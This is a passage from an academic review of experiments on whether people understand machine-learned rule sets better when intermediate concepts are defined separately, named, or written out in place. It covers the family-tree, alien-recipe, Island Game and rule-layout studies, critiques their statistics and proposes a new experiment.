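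- **Counterfactual judgement.** The reader also learns of one change to the train, for example that its closed car is now open, and decides whether this affects the correctness of the proposed class.

Lage and colleagues record whether each answer is correct and how many seconds the person took. Before learning the result, the person also rates the explanation from 1 (very easy to use) to 5 (very hard). These measures can favor different rule sets. If readers of the structured rule make fewer mistakes but take twice as long, its value depends on how many decisions the auditor has to check.

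The questions are about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, with a different alien each time. Nobody can know the answers in advance, so differences in performance should come from the explanations. This is a sound way to study the form of a rule, but it removes the subject knowledge an auditor would use to judge whether a rule is sensible, so a reader could answer every question about a rule correctly even if no expert would accept it.

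Readers' answers are also scored against the rule's output, not the output of a network it explains. In the earlier example with a fidelity of 18/20, a reader who applied the rule perfectly would still mispredict the network's output on two of the 20 neighbouring trains. Scoring the answers against the network would therefore mix the reader's understanding of the rule with the rule's fidelity to the network.

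*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) judges an explanation by how much it could improve a person's decisions beyond what the person can do without it. It reanalyses two earlier studies and finds that when people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews, the explanations gave them usable information and their decisions improved. When people judged whether a text was positive or negative, most explanations added little to what they could already work out. By this standard, a perfect reasoner would gain equally from a flat rule and its folded version, because each can be derived from the other, so any difference in value must come from the limits of real readers.

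### Whether a rule convinces people

Fürnkranz and colleagues separate understanding a rule from agreeing with it. One model is more justifiable than another if it violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge. It is more plausible if the user is more likely to accept it. For example, a rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones is easy to apply but hard to justify.

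Folding doesn't change the rule's answers, so it doesn't affect some of these constraints, such as a requirement that a higher dose should never lower the predicted risk. The grouping may matter for constraints on which variables belong together.

To measure plausibility, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people pairs of rules and asked which was more plausible, on a scale from −2 (strong preference for the second rule) to +2 (strong preference for the first). The instructions said that the rules might be wrong and that participants didn't need to check them. The researchers also chose topics that participants could understand but not judge reliably, such as the quality of living in cities. The ratings therefore measure how convincing people find the rules. An auditor needs more than these ratings, because a convincing rule can still describe a faulty model, or describe a model wrongly.

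### Finding a planted fault

A more direct test for an audit is to plant a known fault and record whether the auditor finds it, where the auditor locates it and how long the search takes. Asking auditors which tool they prefer doesn't show how many faults they found or missed. *HiBug2* (2025) reports such preferences from four practitioners who used two tools to look for groups of images that a classifier got wrong. All four preferred the new tool on all four criteria.

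Two recent studies show how to score the search more strictly, though they tested AI agents rather than people. In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026), researchers planted errors in the specification for a piece of scientific software without telling the agent. They counted an error as detected only if the agent's log identified it as a defect, named the affected relation and proposed a correction. They also edited any nearby text that would have revealed the error by contradicting it.

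*SWEeper-Bench* (2026) divides the search for software bugs into stages. Averaged over 14 agents, 75.4% of attempts reached the feature that contained the bug, but only 50.0% identified the faulty behaviour, and 40.8% passed the last stage. In one task, an agent saw the faulty behaviour but decided it was intended because the existing tests expected it. These percentages don't measure how human auditors perform, but people can also see a fault and take it for normal.

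A version of the experiment for the trains could use the network from the first section, which relies on the shape of the load because of a coincidence in its training data. One group of auditors would see the flat rule and another would see the structured one. The experimenter would record whether they object to the rule, which condition they blame and how long they take. An auditor who rejects concept B has narrowed the fault to two conditions, while one who names the load condition has found it. Some of the explanations should come from sound models, since otherwise an auditor who objected to everything would get a perfect score for detection.

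### Acceptable simplification and unfaithfulness

An explanation can score well with readers because it leaves out the difficult parts. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) aims to separate legitimate simplification from deception. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong" and that people should stop using such models for high-stakes decisions. Sullivan replies that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth. Scientists routinely use idealizations, which deliberately distort what they study.

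Folding a rule keeps every condition in the definitions, so it is not a simplification in this sense. The local rule is a simplification because it covers only a neighbourhood of similar cases, but it does not mislead a reader who knows the limits of that neighbourhood. Calling concept A a "short closed car" would be unfaithful, because a reader who trusted the name would reject some trains that the rule accepts.

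This distinction matters more in light of recent work on explanations for users. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose explanations that help practitioners see why a recommendation makes sense in their situation, favouring plausibility in context over exhaustive detail about the algorithm where appropriate. These would add to the existing methods used for validation and auditing, and Meske and colleagues raise the question of how to keep them faithful. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) warns against both faithful explanations that nobody can use and readable ones with only a weak connection to what the model did. The first study behind *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* found examples of the second kind, including explanations that presented false alarms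 as real security holes.

One way to test whether a simplification is harmless is to ask readers to predict the model's answers on cases the explanation is meant to cover. If their predictions remain correct, the simplification is harmless for predicting the model's answers. But correct predictions don't guarantee that the explanation gives the right reason. If two features occur in exactly the same neighbouring trains, a rule about one of them will lead readers to the right answers even when the network relies on the other. To expose the error, the experimenter would have to include altered trains that have only one of the two features and compare the readers' predictions with the network's answers.

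## Do people understand rules better when intermediate concepts have names?

Familiar names seem to help people apply a rule, and people who can say what a rule means answer more questions about it correctly. But in the main experiments on invented concepts, the concept itself never had a familiar name. Readers always saw it as `p1` and had to work out that it meant "parent".

### The same rule with `p1` and with "parent"

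Here is the structured grandparent program, with an anonymous concept on the left and a named one on the right:

```
p(x, y)  ← p1(x, z), p1(z, y)     p(x, y)      ← parent(x, z), parent(z, y)
p1(x, y) ← father(x, y)           parent(x, y) ← father(x, y)
p1(x, y) ← mother(x, y)           parent(x, y) ← mother(x, y)
```

Suppose John is Harry's father, Harry is Sam's father, and the question is whether `p` holds between John and Sam. To use the first line of the anonymous program, the reader has to look up `p1`, notice that it has two alternative definitions, take both back to the first line, and apply them twice. A reader who recognises `p1` as "parent" can skip most of this, because the first line then means "a parent of a parent", which readers already know how to check. The named program gives the reader that meaning from the start, so the definitions are needed only to confirm that "parent"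 has its usual meaning.

The flat program has no `p1` to recognise, but the reader has to see that its four rules together cover every grandparent.

### The family-tree experiment

In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues tested such programs on cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück in April 2016. Muggleton and colleagues reported this experiment again in 2018, along with a second one, so the two papers contain only one set of results on invented concepts.

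Of the 87 students who took part, three did not finish, and the researchers excluded six who answered "don't know" to more than half of the questions. The remaining 78 had all passed at least one course in Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules.

Each student saw a family tree, the facts behind it and a program for an unnamed relation `p`. There were four problems, in which `p` stood for grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, always in that order. The researchers varied three things:

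- Some students saw ordinary first names and the relations "father" and "mother". Others saw two-letter codes for the people, and `q1` and `q2` for the relations.
- Each student got a program with `p1` for two of the problems and a flat program for the other two.
- Some students had to suggest a meaningful name for `p`, and for `p1` if it occurred, before they answered the questions. Others did so afterwards.

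Five of the seven questions on each problem asked whether `p` holds between two given people. The other two asked, for example, for everyone who has the relation `p` to Bob. The score was the number of correct answers. Students saw the tree and the program again on the page with the first question, so the test relied less on memory than the formal definition of comprehensibility requires.

### Familiar names helped, but the clearest result has a flaw

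Students who saw familiar names had higher average scores on all four problems. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level only on the grandfather problem, where it was an estimated 1.55 points out of seven (p = 0.03). On the great-grandparent problem it was 1.12 points (p = 0.069). The effect of familiar names on the grandfather problem also depended on whether the program contained `p1` (p = 0.017).

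But the two grandfather programs, as both papers print them, define different relations. The flat program requires x to be the father of y's father or mother, which covers both grandfathers. The main rule of the other program is `p(x, y) ← p1(x, z), father(z, y)`, where `p1` means "parent", so it covers both parents of y's father, including the grandmother. In the experiment's family tree, Matilda is the mother of Harry's father, John, so the second program wrongly makes her Harry's grandfather. It also misses Jake, who is Ted's grandfather through Ted's mother, Alice. The correct rule would be `p(x, y) ← father(x, z), p1(z, y)`.

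This may just be a printing error. But if the students saw the programs as printed, the grandfather problem compared two different relations as well as two forms of a rule, and "grandfather" was the wrong name for one of them. The other three problems are safer to rely on because their two programs match. On those, familiar names had no clearly significant effect.

Experience also seems to matter. In a pilot study, 13 of 16 computer science students at Imperial College London answered every question correctly. Schmid and colleagues report that neither familiar names nor `p1` helped this group, and suggest that complete beginners might show stronger or different effects.

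### Did `p1` help by itself?

Schmid and colleagues expected an invented concept to help when it makes the program shorter. The first two columns of the table below give each program's textual complexity, the count of symbols and variables from the previous section. The rest shows how students scored depending on whether they named `p` correctly:

| Problem | Complexity, flat | Complexity, with `p1` | Students who named `p` correctly | Score, correct name | Score, wrong name | Score, no name |
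|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 28 of 78 | 6.68 | 5.15 | 4.75 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 50 of 78 | 6.56 | 5.04 | 3.40 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 54 of 78 | 6.76 | 5.78 | 3.00 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 32 of 78 | 5.75 | 3.08 | 2.86 |

Using `p1` shortens the definition of great-grandparent the most, from eight rules to three. Even there, the researchers found a benefit only among students who saw anonymous names and answered the questions before naming anything. Among these students, those given `p1` scored about 1.6 points higher than those without it (p = 0.09). If the groups were of similar size, this comparison had about ten students on each side, and it is one of several the researchers could have made. They call the hypothesis partially confirmed, which overstates the strength of this evidence.

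On the ancestor problem, by contrast, students who saw anonymous names and no `p1` scored highest, which surprised the researchers. They planned to repeat the experiment with the problems in a different order, since ancestor always came last and students may have been tired.

Cutting the text by three quarters produced at most a weak, local improvement. A shorter program has fewer rules to read, but the reader has to work out `p1` first, and these effects may have largely cancelled out.

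### People who found the name scored higher

Students who named `p` correctly and those who named it wrongly differed much more clearly, by 1 to 2.7 points on each problem (p < 0.001 for all four). Two raters judged the names. Many wrong names for grandparent were too specific, such as "grandson" or "grandfather", while wrong names for ancestor were usually too general, such as "related". Most students recognised family relations even when the program used codes, though a few described grandparent in terms like "connected via an internode".

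The researchers conclude that understanding a program correlates with being able to name it. But they did not control which students knew the name. Students better at reading logic programs could probably both answer the questions and find the name, so the gap overstates how much a student would gain from being told it. The table also covers names for `p`, the program's conclusion, not for the intermediate concept `p1`.

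The evidence from response times was weaker. Students who took longer on a problem tended to score lower (r = −0.38), which the researchers count as confirming another hypothesis, although a correlation this size leaves most of the variation in scores unexplained. Students also tended to give correct names faster than wrong ones, except for ancestor, but the difference was significant only for the flat grandfather program. The researchers call this hypothesis partially confirmed. They suggest that when a reader can't quickly name a concept, software could show examples of it, for instance by highlighting pairs of people in the tree.

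### Why asking for names didn't help

Students who had to name the relation first did no better overall than students who named it afterwards. Schmid and colleagues had expected naming it first to help, because someone who knows what a relation means can skip part of the work of evaluating the rules.

One likely reason is that asking students to name a concept doesn't ensure that they find the right name. On the grandfather and ancestor problems, more students gave a wrong name than a right one. A student who decides that `p` means "grandson" and answers accordingly may do worse than one who works through the rules.

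Another explanation is that the two groups probably behaved alike. In the Imperial pilot, about a third of the students made notes on the questionnaire, and some of these notes showed that students had named the relations before answering, without being told to. In the main experiment, everyone had to name the relations at some point, so after the first problem, students in the "afterwards" group knew they would be asked for names. `p1` also had the same definition whenever it appeared, so a student who had worked it out once could reuse the answer.

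The null result therefore suggests that telling an auditor to think of names for the concepts is unlikely to help much. It provides little evidence about the value of supplying a good name.

### A rule that people could apply but not find

Muggleton and colleagues ran their second experiment in December 2016 to test the ultra-strong criterion, which requires a program to teach people something they could not learn from the examples alone. The participants were 43 undergraduates from Osnabrück, again with a good background in Prolog.

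The researchers disguised the grandparent problem as chemistry. Students read lists of made-up observations about two reactions, `q1` and `q2`, and of pairs of substances that were or were not linked by an "exothermic" reaction. The hidden rule was that a pair is linked if two reactions in a row lead from the first substance to the second. The flat version takes four rules, one for each combination of `q1` and `q2`, such as `exothermic(x, y) ← q1(x, z), q2(z, y)`.

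One group of 22 students first tried to find the rule from the examples. Thirteen wrote an answer, and only one was right. The researchers left that student out of the score comparison. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of seven on the usual kind of questions. After seeing the four rules found by a learning program, they averaged 5.24 on a similar set. A second group of 21 did an unrelated task before seeing the rules and averaged 4.33. The difference between 5.24 and 4.33 was not significant.

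The result is good evidence that people can use a rule they could not discover, and the second group's score suggests that practice alone does not explain the gain. But part of the gain may come from students becoming more willing to commit to an answer. Someone who guessed at random and never chose "don't know" would score about 3, so the starting score of 1.76 probably reflects many "don't know" answers.

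The experiment provides no evidence that structure helps, because everyone saw the same flat rules, without `p1`. If anything, it shows that people can manage without meaningful concepts. `q1` and `q2` had no familiar meaning, and knowing that an exothermic reaction releases heat would not have helped anyone find or apply the rule.

### When explanations made people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, looked for cases where a learned rule harms understanding. They used the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses that stopped people from relying on what they already knew. Players take turns occupying nine territories, and a player wins by holding all three territories on one island or three instances of the same resource. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect.

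The learning program received one concept, a pair, which means two of a player's marks in a winning line whose third place is empty. The concept greatly simplifies the rule for winning in two moves. Without it, the rule is to make a move after which the opponent can neither win at once nor stop you from winning on your next turn, so you have to imagine every reply. With it, you only have to count, because the rule is to make a move that leaves you with two pairs and the opponent with none.

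From 90 people recruited online, the researchers analysed 58 whose initial performance was close to average. All of them learned what a pair is and practised on nine positions with feedback on which move was right. Half also saw written and visual explanations based on the program's rules. Everyone answered 15 questions before the training and 15 after it, five for each length of win:

| Positions | Effect of the explanations |
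|---|---|
| Win in one move | no significant difference |
| Win in two moves | better than without explanations (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | performance fell (p = 0.005) |

A smaller student sample showed no significant effect, but with only seven people in one group and two in the other, it was very unlikely to detect one.

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window", meaning that an explanation helps only if it is short enough to learn and takes less effort to apply than solving the problem directly. The rule for winning in one move saves no effort, since anyone can see an immediate win. The rule for winning in three moves is too long, with seven clauses in full. When the researchers asked people to describe their strategy for these positions, no description met the researchers' standard for high quality, and few people mentioned more than two of the rule's conditions.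 People who remember only part of a long rule may apply it wrongly and do worse than if they had solved the problem without it.

The learned program contained invented concepts for the three-move win, with names such as `win_3_2`, but the researchers unfolded them before writing the explanations. The people who did worse had therefore seen something closer to a flat rule. The experiment had no structured version to compare, so it can't show whether structure would have helped them. It also doesn't isolate the benefit of the concept of a pair, because the group without explanations had learned that concept too. The researchers propose breaking long strategies into smaller pieces as the next step.

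### Learning the intermediate concept first

In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) used a sorting task to study whether people learn to sort better if they learn to merge first. Merge sort puts a list in order by repeatedly merging shorter lists that are already ordered, so merging is an intermediate concept in the definition of sorting.

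Participants arranged pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance to compare two at a time. Some practised merging before sorting, and others practised sorting first. In each case, half saw explanations of merging from a learned program. The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 who scored close to average on a short reasoning test, in four groups of 19 or 20. They graded each answer by how closely its order matched the correct one.

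People who learned merging first did significantly better on the final sorting test (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting, and they did not significantly change the effect of learning order.

However, the sorting test always came last. People who practised sorting first did the whole merging part before taking the test, while the others took it almost immediately after practising sorting. The people who practised sorting first may simply have forgotten more.

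The methods people used also suggest that they may not have built much on merging. Ai and colleagues compared each person's sequence of weighings with those of standard sorting methods. Among people who had learned merging first, merge sort was the best match for only 2.5% of final-test attempts by those given explanations and 10% by those given none. Among people who had practised sorting first, the figures were 2.5% with explanations and 5.3% without. So if learning merging first did help, it was mostly not because people used merging as a step in sorting. It may have taught them something more general, such as how to use the balance efficiently.

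Participants operated a merging machine called the "blue star" and a sorting machine called the "purple diamond", and never saw the words "merge" or "sort" for them. If learning the intermediate concept first helped, it did so even with a meaningless label, because people had learned the concept through practice. A structured explanation usually gives the main rule first and the definitions below it. The result is a reason to try putting the definitions first when readers don't know the concepts, though reading a two-line definition is very different from a training session.

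### Names from language models

A person who reads one grandparent program can work out what `p1` means without help. That is less realistic for a large rule set with dozens of invented concepts, the case Gentili and colleagues have in mind. They point out that unnamed concepts also make it harder for programmers to find errors in the rules, and in 2025 they knew of no system that renamed such concepts automatically. Language models gave promising results in their tests, which used hand-crafted rules. *ADVENT* (2026) extends the role of language models from naming concepts to inventing them.

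If the same model proposes both the concept and its name, the name will probably sound sensible, but readers may still misunderstand the rule. Asking people or other models whether the name fits would not settle this, so it would be better to test readers with the Osnabrück questions. One group would see `p1`, a second the language model's name, a third "parent", and a fourth the flat rules. If people scored higher with the model's name than with `p1`, the name would have helped them apply the rule. If they scored the same with it as with "parent", the model's name would be as good as the standard word.

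### What a name adds to a grouping

Grouping lets a rule set state repeated conditions once, but the reader then has to look up an unfamiliar symbol. A name can remove most of that effort, but only if it connects the symbol to something the reader already knows. "Parent" should therefore help more than `p1`, although both programs have the same length and give the same answers. In the experiments, `p1` alone made little difference, while students who recognised the relation did much better. These results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

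The benefit also depends on whether people already have a name for the concept, and they have none for the train concept A. An accurate label such as "has a short car and has a closed car" only repeats the definition, and people would have to learn a shorter one just as they would have to learn `p1`. Naming is more likely to help auditors if the explanation's groupings match concepts they already use.

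## Do separately defined concepts speed people up or slow them down?

In the experiments that test this most directly, people took longer with rules that used separately defined concepts than with rules that had the same conditions written out in place, but their accuracy hardly changed. The concepts were unfamiliar and changed with every question, so the results apply best to someone reading a single new explanation and may not hold for someone who works with the same concepts every day.

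### Explicit and implicit concepts

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, the conference version of their study with the aliens, compared explicit and implicit concepts. A rule set defines an explicit concept once and then refers to it by name. An implicit concept is the same group of conditions written out wherever a rule needs it. The example below simplifies one from an earlier run of the experiment, which Narayanan, Chen and colleagues described in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018):

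```
Explicit
  windy            ← checking the news or coughing
  fruit and grains ← weekend and windy

Implicit
  fruit and grains ← weekend and (checking the news or coughing)
```

Under both versions, an alien that coughs at the weekend should get fruit and grains. With the explicit version, the reader must first find the line that defines "windy".

The recipe domain (the aliens' food) and the clinical domain (their medical treatment) had the same logical structure. The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and assigned 150 to each of six experiments. Two experiments, one per domain, tested concepts, and the other four tested the length of the rule set and the repetition of terms.

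The analysis included only people who got every question right in one of two practice rounds. This left 62 people in the recipe version of the concept experiment and 55 in the clinical version. The results therefore describe people who could follow logical rules fairly well, as most auditors presumably can.

Each person answered 18 questions. The rule sets contained one, three or five concepts, either explicit or implicit. Each of these six combinations appeared once with each of the three tasks (simulation, verification and counterfactual judgement). Every rule set had four rules, plus one line for each explicit concept. The instructions put accuracy first and speed second.

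Lage and colleagues had predicted that explicit concepts would be faster, because they replace long lines with short ones. They found the opposite:

| Estimated effect | Clinical | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each further concept | +6.0 s (p < 0.0001) | +5.9 s (p < 0.0001) |
| Time with implicit instead of explicit concepts | −13.0 s (p = 0.00002) | −7.9 s (p = 0.0005) |
| Difficulty rating with implicit concepts (scale of 1 to 5) | −0.23 (p = 0.00004) | −0.12 (p = 0.017) |
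| Accuracy with implicit concepts | no significant difference (p = 0.09) | no significant difference (p = 0.22) |

The times cover only correct answers. The figure of about six seconds combines explicit and implicit concepts, so it is the extra time for one more group of conditions, whether or not the rules define that group separately. Defining concepts separately added the 8 to 13 seconds in the second row, or roughly three to four seconds per concept, since the rule sets had three concepts on average. The analysis doesn't show whether the gap grows with the number of concepts.

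### The text and the table disagree

The conference paper's table shows that people found implicit concepts easier only in the clinical domain, although the text says this was true only in the recipe domain. The researchers corrected for the 66 tests in the table, so a result needs a p-value below about 0.0008 to count as significant, and the clinical rating meets that threshold but the recipe rating does not.

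The same reversal occurs elsewhere. According to the text, the length of the rule set significantly affected response times only in the recipe domain, but the table shows a significant effect only in the clinical domain. Two other statements, about the verification and counterfactual questions, also name the opposite domain from the table. The technical report contains the same contradictions.

A single swap of the two domain labels, in either the text or the table, would explain all of them, so it is unclear which domain had the 13-second difference and which had the 8-second one. This does not affect the main result, because implicit concepts were significantly faster in both domains.

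### The earlier run

The 2018 run gave a similar result with different people. Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people for six experiments and kept 77 in the recipe version of the concept experiment and 73 in the clinical one. Participants did only the verification task, with one to five concepts. They were faster with implicit concepts, by 15.3 seconds in the recipe domain and 11.8 seconds in the clinical one. The difference in accuracy was again not significant.

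Accuracy in the clinical domain rose slightly with the number of concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that harder explanations may make people think more carefully. The 2019 run found no such rise. The two runs share most of their researchers and use similar materials, so they show that the slowdown is repeatable in this setting, but not that it would occur in others.

Some of the slowdown probably comes from having more lines to read. In the 2019 experiment on length, each extra line added just over a second, so three extra definitions would account for three or four of the 8 to 13 seconds. In the 2018 run, each extra line added more than three seconds, which would account for most of the difference. These comparisons are rough, because the reader has to use a definition but may only need to glance at an ordinary extra rule. Still, they suggest that a tidier display could recover part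 of the lost time.

### Why the design may count against structure

Readers cannot tell from the name "windy" that its definition involves checking the news or coughing. The name may even be worse than a code such as `p1`, because "windy" already means something else. Readers who cannot guess or remember the definition have to look it up.

The definitions also saved little or no space. Lage and colleagues used each explicit concept twice, so defining a concept with two conditions, such as "windy", saved no conditions and added a line. Their rules could also contain "or", so writing out a concept with alternatives made a line longer without multiplying the number of rules. The experiment therefore did not test the case where structure shortens a rule set most, as when ten structured rules replace 27 flat ones.

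Participants had no chance to get used to a concept either, since every question involved a new alien. When the researchers reused a rule set's logic for another task, they shuffled the words so that people wouldn't remember it.

Finally, the researchers deliberately made each answer depend on every concept, so that nobody could skim for the one relevant definition. This removes a possible benefit of structure, which is that readers can skip definitions they don't need. In the 2018 run, some concepts were also used to define others, so the reader had to follow a chain.

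An auditor who reads a single explanation from Srinivasan and colleagues' method is in much the same position. The concept labels have no fixed meaning, and each concept appears only once in the main rule, so concepts are reused even less than in the alien study. Because "and" joins all the conditions, the auditor has to check every one to confirm that the rule applies. The alien study is therefore a reasonable guide to this kind of reading, and its results favour the flat version.

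It is less informative about auditing hundreds of decisions by the same model with a fixed set of concepts, because the auditor could learn the definitions once and reuse them. An auditor with subject knowledge may also recognise some of the concepts and can stop checking a rule as soon as one condition fails.

### Tables, trees, lists and sets

Researchers have also compared whole formats for presenting rules. A decision table lists combinations of feature values with their outcomes, keeping each feature in a fixed place. A decision tree arranges the same information as a sequence of tests. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared these two formats with lists of rules by testing inexperienced readers on a credit-scoring problem. The readers were most accurate with the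 tables and preferred them.

Other comparisons found different formats to be best. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) reviews a 1992 study by Subramanian and others in which trees supported decisions better than tables. It also describes a study in which structured if-then-else text did better than both when people had to find the conditions that lead to a given action. The best format probably depends on whether the reader is looking for the outcome of a case or the conditions that lead to an outcome.

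A tree is hierarchical in a different sense from a structured explanation. Its branches divide the cases into smaller groups, but its branching points are not defined concepts that other rules can use. Comparisons of trees with tables therefore provide only weak evidence for or against intermediate concepts.

A more relevant comparison is between rule lists, in which the first rule that applies decides, and decision sets, in which each rule stands alone. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec compared the two in 2016 by asking people to describe where a model's decision changes from one class to another. Lage and colleagues report that people in that study were faster and more accurate with decision sets.

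One possible reason is that readers of a decision set don't have to look elsewhere to understand a line. In a rule list, the meaning of a line depends on the lines above it, and in a structured rule set it depends on the definitions. The slowdown in the alien study would then be one example of a more general effect of having to look elsewhere. If so, a concept that readers already know should slow them down much less, because they don't need to look up its definition.

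### How much layout matters

Layout can change reading times even when the rules stay the same. In *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021), Yuan and colleagues recruited 338 people and analysed the answers of 303, in four groups of 73 to 78. Everyone saw the same 18 flat rules, which used eight features and had at most three conditions each.

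The rules came from diabetes data. In a pilot study, people could guess the answers from general knowledge, so the researchers renamed the features after minerals, such as calcium, and said the rules predicted the risk of an invented disease. One group read the rules as ordinary lines of text. For the other three groups, each feature had its own column, and the cells contained symbols, graphics or both.

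In one task, people found the most common prediction for a person with, say, high calcium. With ordinary text, this took over 40 seconds on average. Columns with symbols saved 18.4 seconds, and replacing the symbols with graphics saved only about one second more. In the other task, people started from a prediction, such as high risk, and looked for the most common value of a feature. This took about 40 seconds with ordinary text, and columns saved 7.4 seconds with symbols and 11.5 with graphics. Average accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points in either task.

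These savings are similar in size to the effect of implicit concepts in the alien study, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. A structured explanation could therefore be slower to use than a flat one just because its definitions are hard to find on the page. Lage and colleagues suggest highlighting the terms that apply to the current case, which might reduce the delay. Yuan and colleagues tested only flat rules, so their study doesn't show whether columns would help as much when some features are concepts.

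### Preferences in recent studies

Two recent studies found that people tend to like explanations that keep some intermediate structure. *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) simplified the explanations of a logic-based program that detects events such as illegal fishing, because the program's full chain of reasoning is too complicated for most users. Some versions left out the rules that link facts to conclusions, while others kept them in footnotes.

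They recruited 123 people online and analysed ratings from 111 of them. Each person rated six pairs of explanations about ships or the weather on a seven-point scale. In most comparisons, people rated the fuller explanation higher, and many said the footnotes helped them connect the facts. But when the fuller version added only routine logical steps, the ratings did not differ significantly, and 65% of people said it contained nothing new.

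The researchers also consulted five people with a defence background. One pointed out that "illegal fishing activities", as defined in the program, didn't have to involve fish. This reader knew the words but still needed the footnote, because the definition was broader than the name suggests.

The study is limited as evidence for structure. Removing the linking rules took away information, whereas a flat rule and its folded version contain the same information. The ratings also measure what people liked, not whether they made better decisions.

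In *HiBRIDGE*, Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) compared hierarchical and flat explanations more directly and measured performance as well as preference. Their program decides what a robot should say in a group conversation and whom it should address. The hierarchical version decides in stages, for example whether to address one person or the whole group, and whether to start a topic or respond to one. The flat version chooses the complete behaviour at once. The researchers fitted decision trees to both versions and turned the trees' paths into explanations.

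Twenty people took part online. For four video clips each, they compared a hierarchical and a flat explanation of the same moment:

| Choice | Number of judgements |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 45 |
| Flat | 23 |
| Both equally good | 7 |
| Neither | 5 |

The preference for hierarchical explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.014). According to the paper's abstract, people also rated these explanations as more helpful. But average satisfaction scores (3.59 for hierarchical and 3.34 for flat) did not differ significantly, and neither did overall ratings on the researchers' own questions.

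The explanations did not help people predict the robot's behaviour either, as accuracy was similar with a hierarchical explanation, a flat one, or none. Nigro and colleagues suggest that the task was hard because several responses were often reasonable. With 20 people, the study could also have missed a modest benefit. Because the explanations came from two different models, the preference may partly reflect their content and not how they were organised.

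Auditors should be cautious about using people's preferences to choose a format. In the alien study, people rated the faster format as easier, but Lage and colleagues warn that this may be because workers on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour when they finish sooner.

### Do these results conflict with those on named concepts?

In the family-tree experiment by Schmid and colleagues, students who recognised a relation answered more questions correctly. This is compatible with the alien study, because the students' advantage was associated with recognising what the program computed, which was impossible for an invented alien preference. The family-tree experiment provided little evidence that adding `p1` to a program improved scores. In the alien study, explicit concepts had no significant effect on accuracy, but they slowed people down.

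The studies thus differ partly in how familiar their concepts were. `p1` was an unfamiliar symbol for a familiar idea, whereas "windy" was a familiar word for conditions that nobody would normally group together. The robot's stages, such as addressing one person or the whole group, had familiar names and meanings. People liked explanations built on these stages but predicted no better with them, so familiar concepts may not be enough to improve performance.

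The studies also differ in reuse, since `p1` kept one definition throughout while the aliens' concepts lasted for one question. Evidence from a different kind of task suggests that repetition matters. *Learning Patterns and Abstractions from Perceptual Sequences* (2025) reports that people who practiced responding to sequences of items came to treat recurring runs as single chunks. People pressed to be fast formed more chunks of two and three items than people pressed to be accurate. They also often built new chunks from earlier ones. A definition in a rule set may likewise become quicker to use with practice, although responding to a sequence is much simpler than applying a rule.

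People also seem to find rules hard to memorise. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), people predicted a model's answers with and without its explanation in view. With rules in view, they were right 78.7% of the time on mushroom data and 74.8% on wine data. With the rules out of view, accuracy fell to 63.9% on both. Accuracy did not drop significantly for people who had seen numerical feature weights. Auditors may therefore need a lot of practice to memorise the definitions, and should keep them in view until they have.

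The type of task explains less, because the alien study found the same general pattern for simulation, verification and counterfactual judgement. But all three tasks required readers to use every concept, so they can't show what happens when readers can ignore some. The participants' training also differed. The students in the family-tree experiment had taken a course in logic programming, where separate definitions are normal, while the people in the alien study had a short tutorial.

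### An experiment that would separate familiarity, reuse and task

Lage and colleagues propose testing whether their result persists when concepts are more familiar or when rule sets use them more often. Their own materials offer a way to do this. Participants in the recipe domain had a dictionary of food categories, in which bagels, rice and pasta counted as grains. An experimenter could turn such a category into a condition and write it in three ways:

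- **Written out:** "if the alien has eaten bagels, rice or pasta".
- **Familiar name:** "if the alien has eaten grains", with a definition of grains.
- **Invented name:** "if the alien has eaten lorps", with the same definition.

All three versions would give the same answers. To vary reuse, half the people reading each version would see the same categories in all 30 questions and the other half would see new ones each time, making six groups. To vary the task, everyone would answer two kinds of questions. In the first, the answer would depend on every category. In the second, the case would already fail a simple condition in the main rule, such as "weekend", so nobody would need the definitions.

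The pattern of response times would show which factors matter:

| If this matters | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Familiarity | "Grains" is faster than "lorps" from the first question. |
| Reuse | "Lorps" starts slowly but catches up when its definition stays the same, and stays slow when the categories change. |
| Task | Named categories do better, compared with written-out ones, on questions that don't require the definitions. |

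More than one of these could be true. If practice only makes readers as fast with the named versions as with the written-out one, it removes the delay caused by separate definitions but gives no advantage in speed. If readers become faster with "lorps" than with the written-out version, structure can save time even when the names mean nothing at first.

The experimenter would have to control for other differences between the versions. The written-out version should contain a few irrelevant rules so that all versions have the same number of lines, and all should use the same column layout. A fixed fee with a bonus for accuracy would give people less reason to rush than a fixed fee alone. The analysis should report times for wrong answers as well as right ones, since a format that leads people to make quick mistakes would otherwise look efficient. The study would probably need many more people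 than the 55 to 62 per domain in the alien study, because it would compare separate groups and measure how the differences between them change with practice.

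## What does an auditor gain from structure, and what can it hide?

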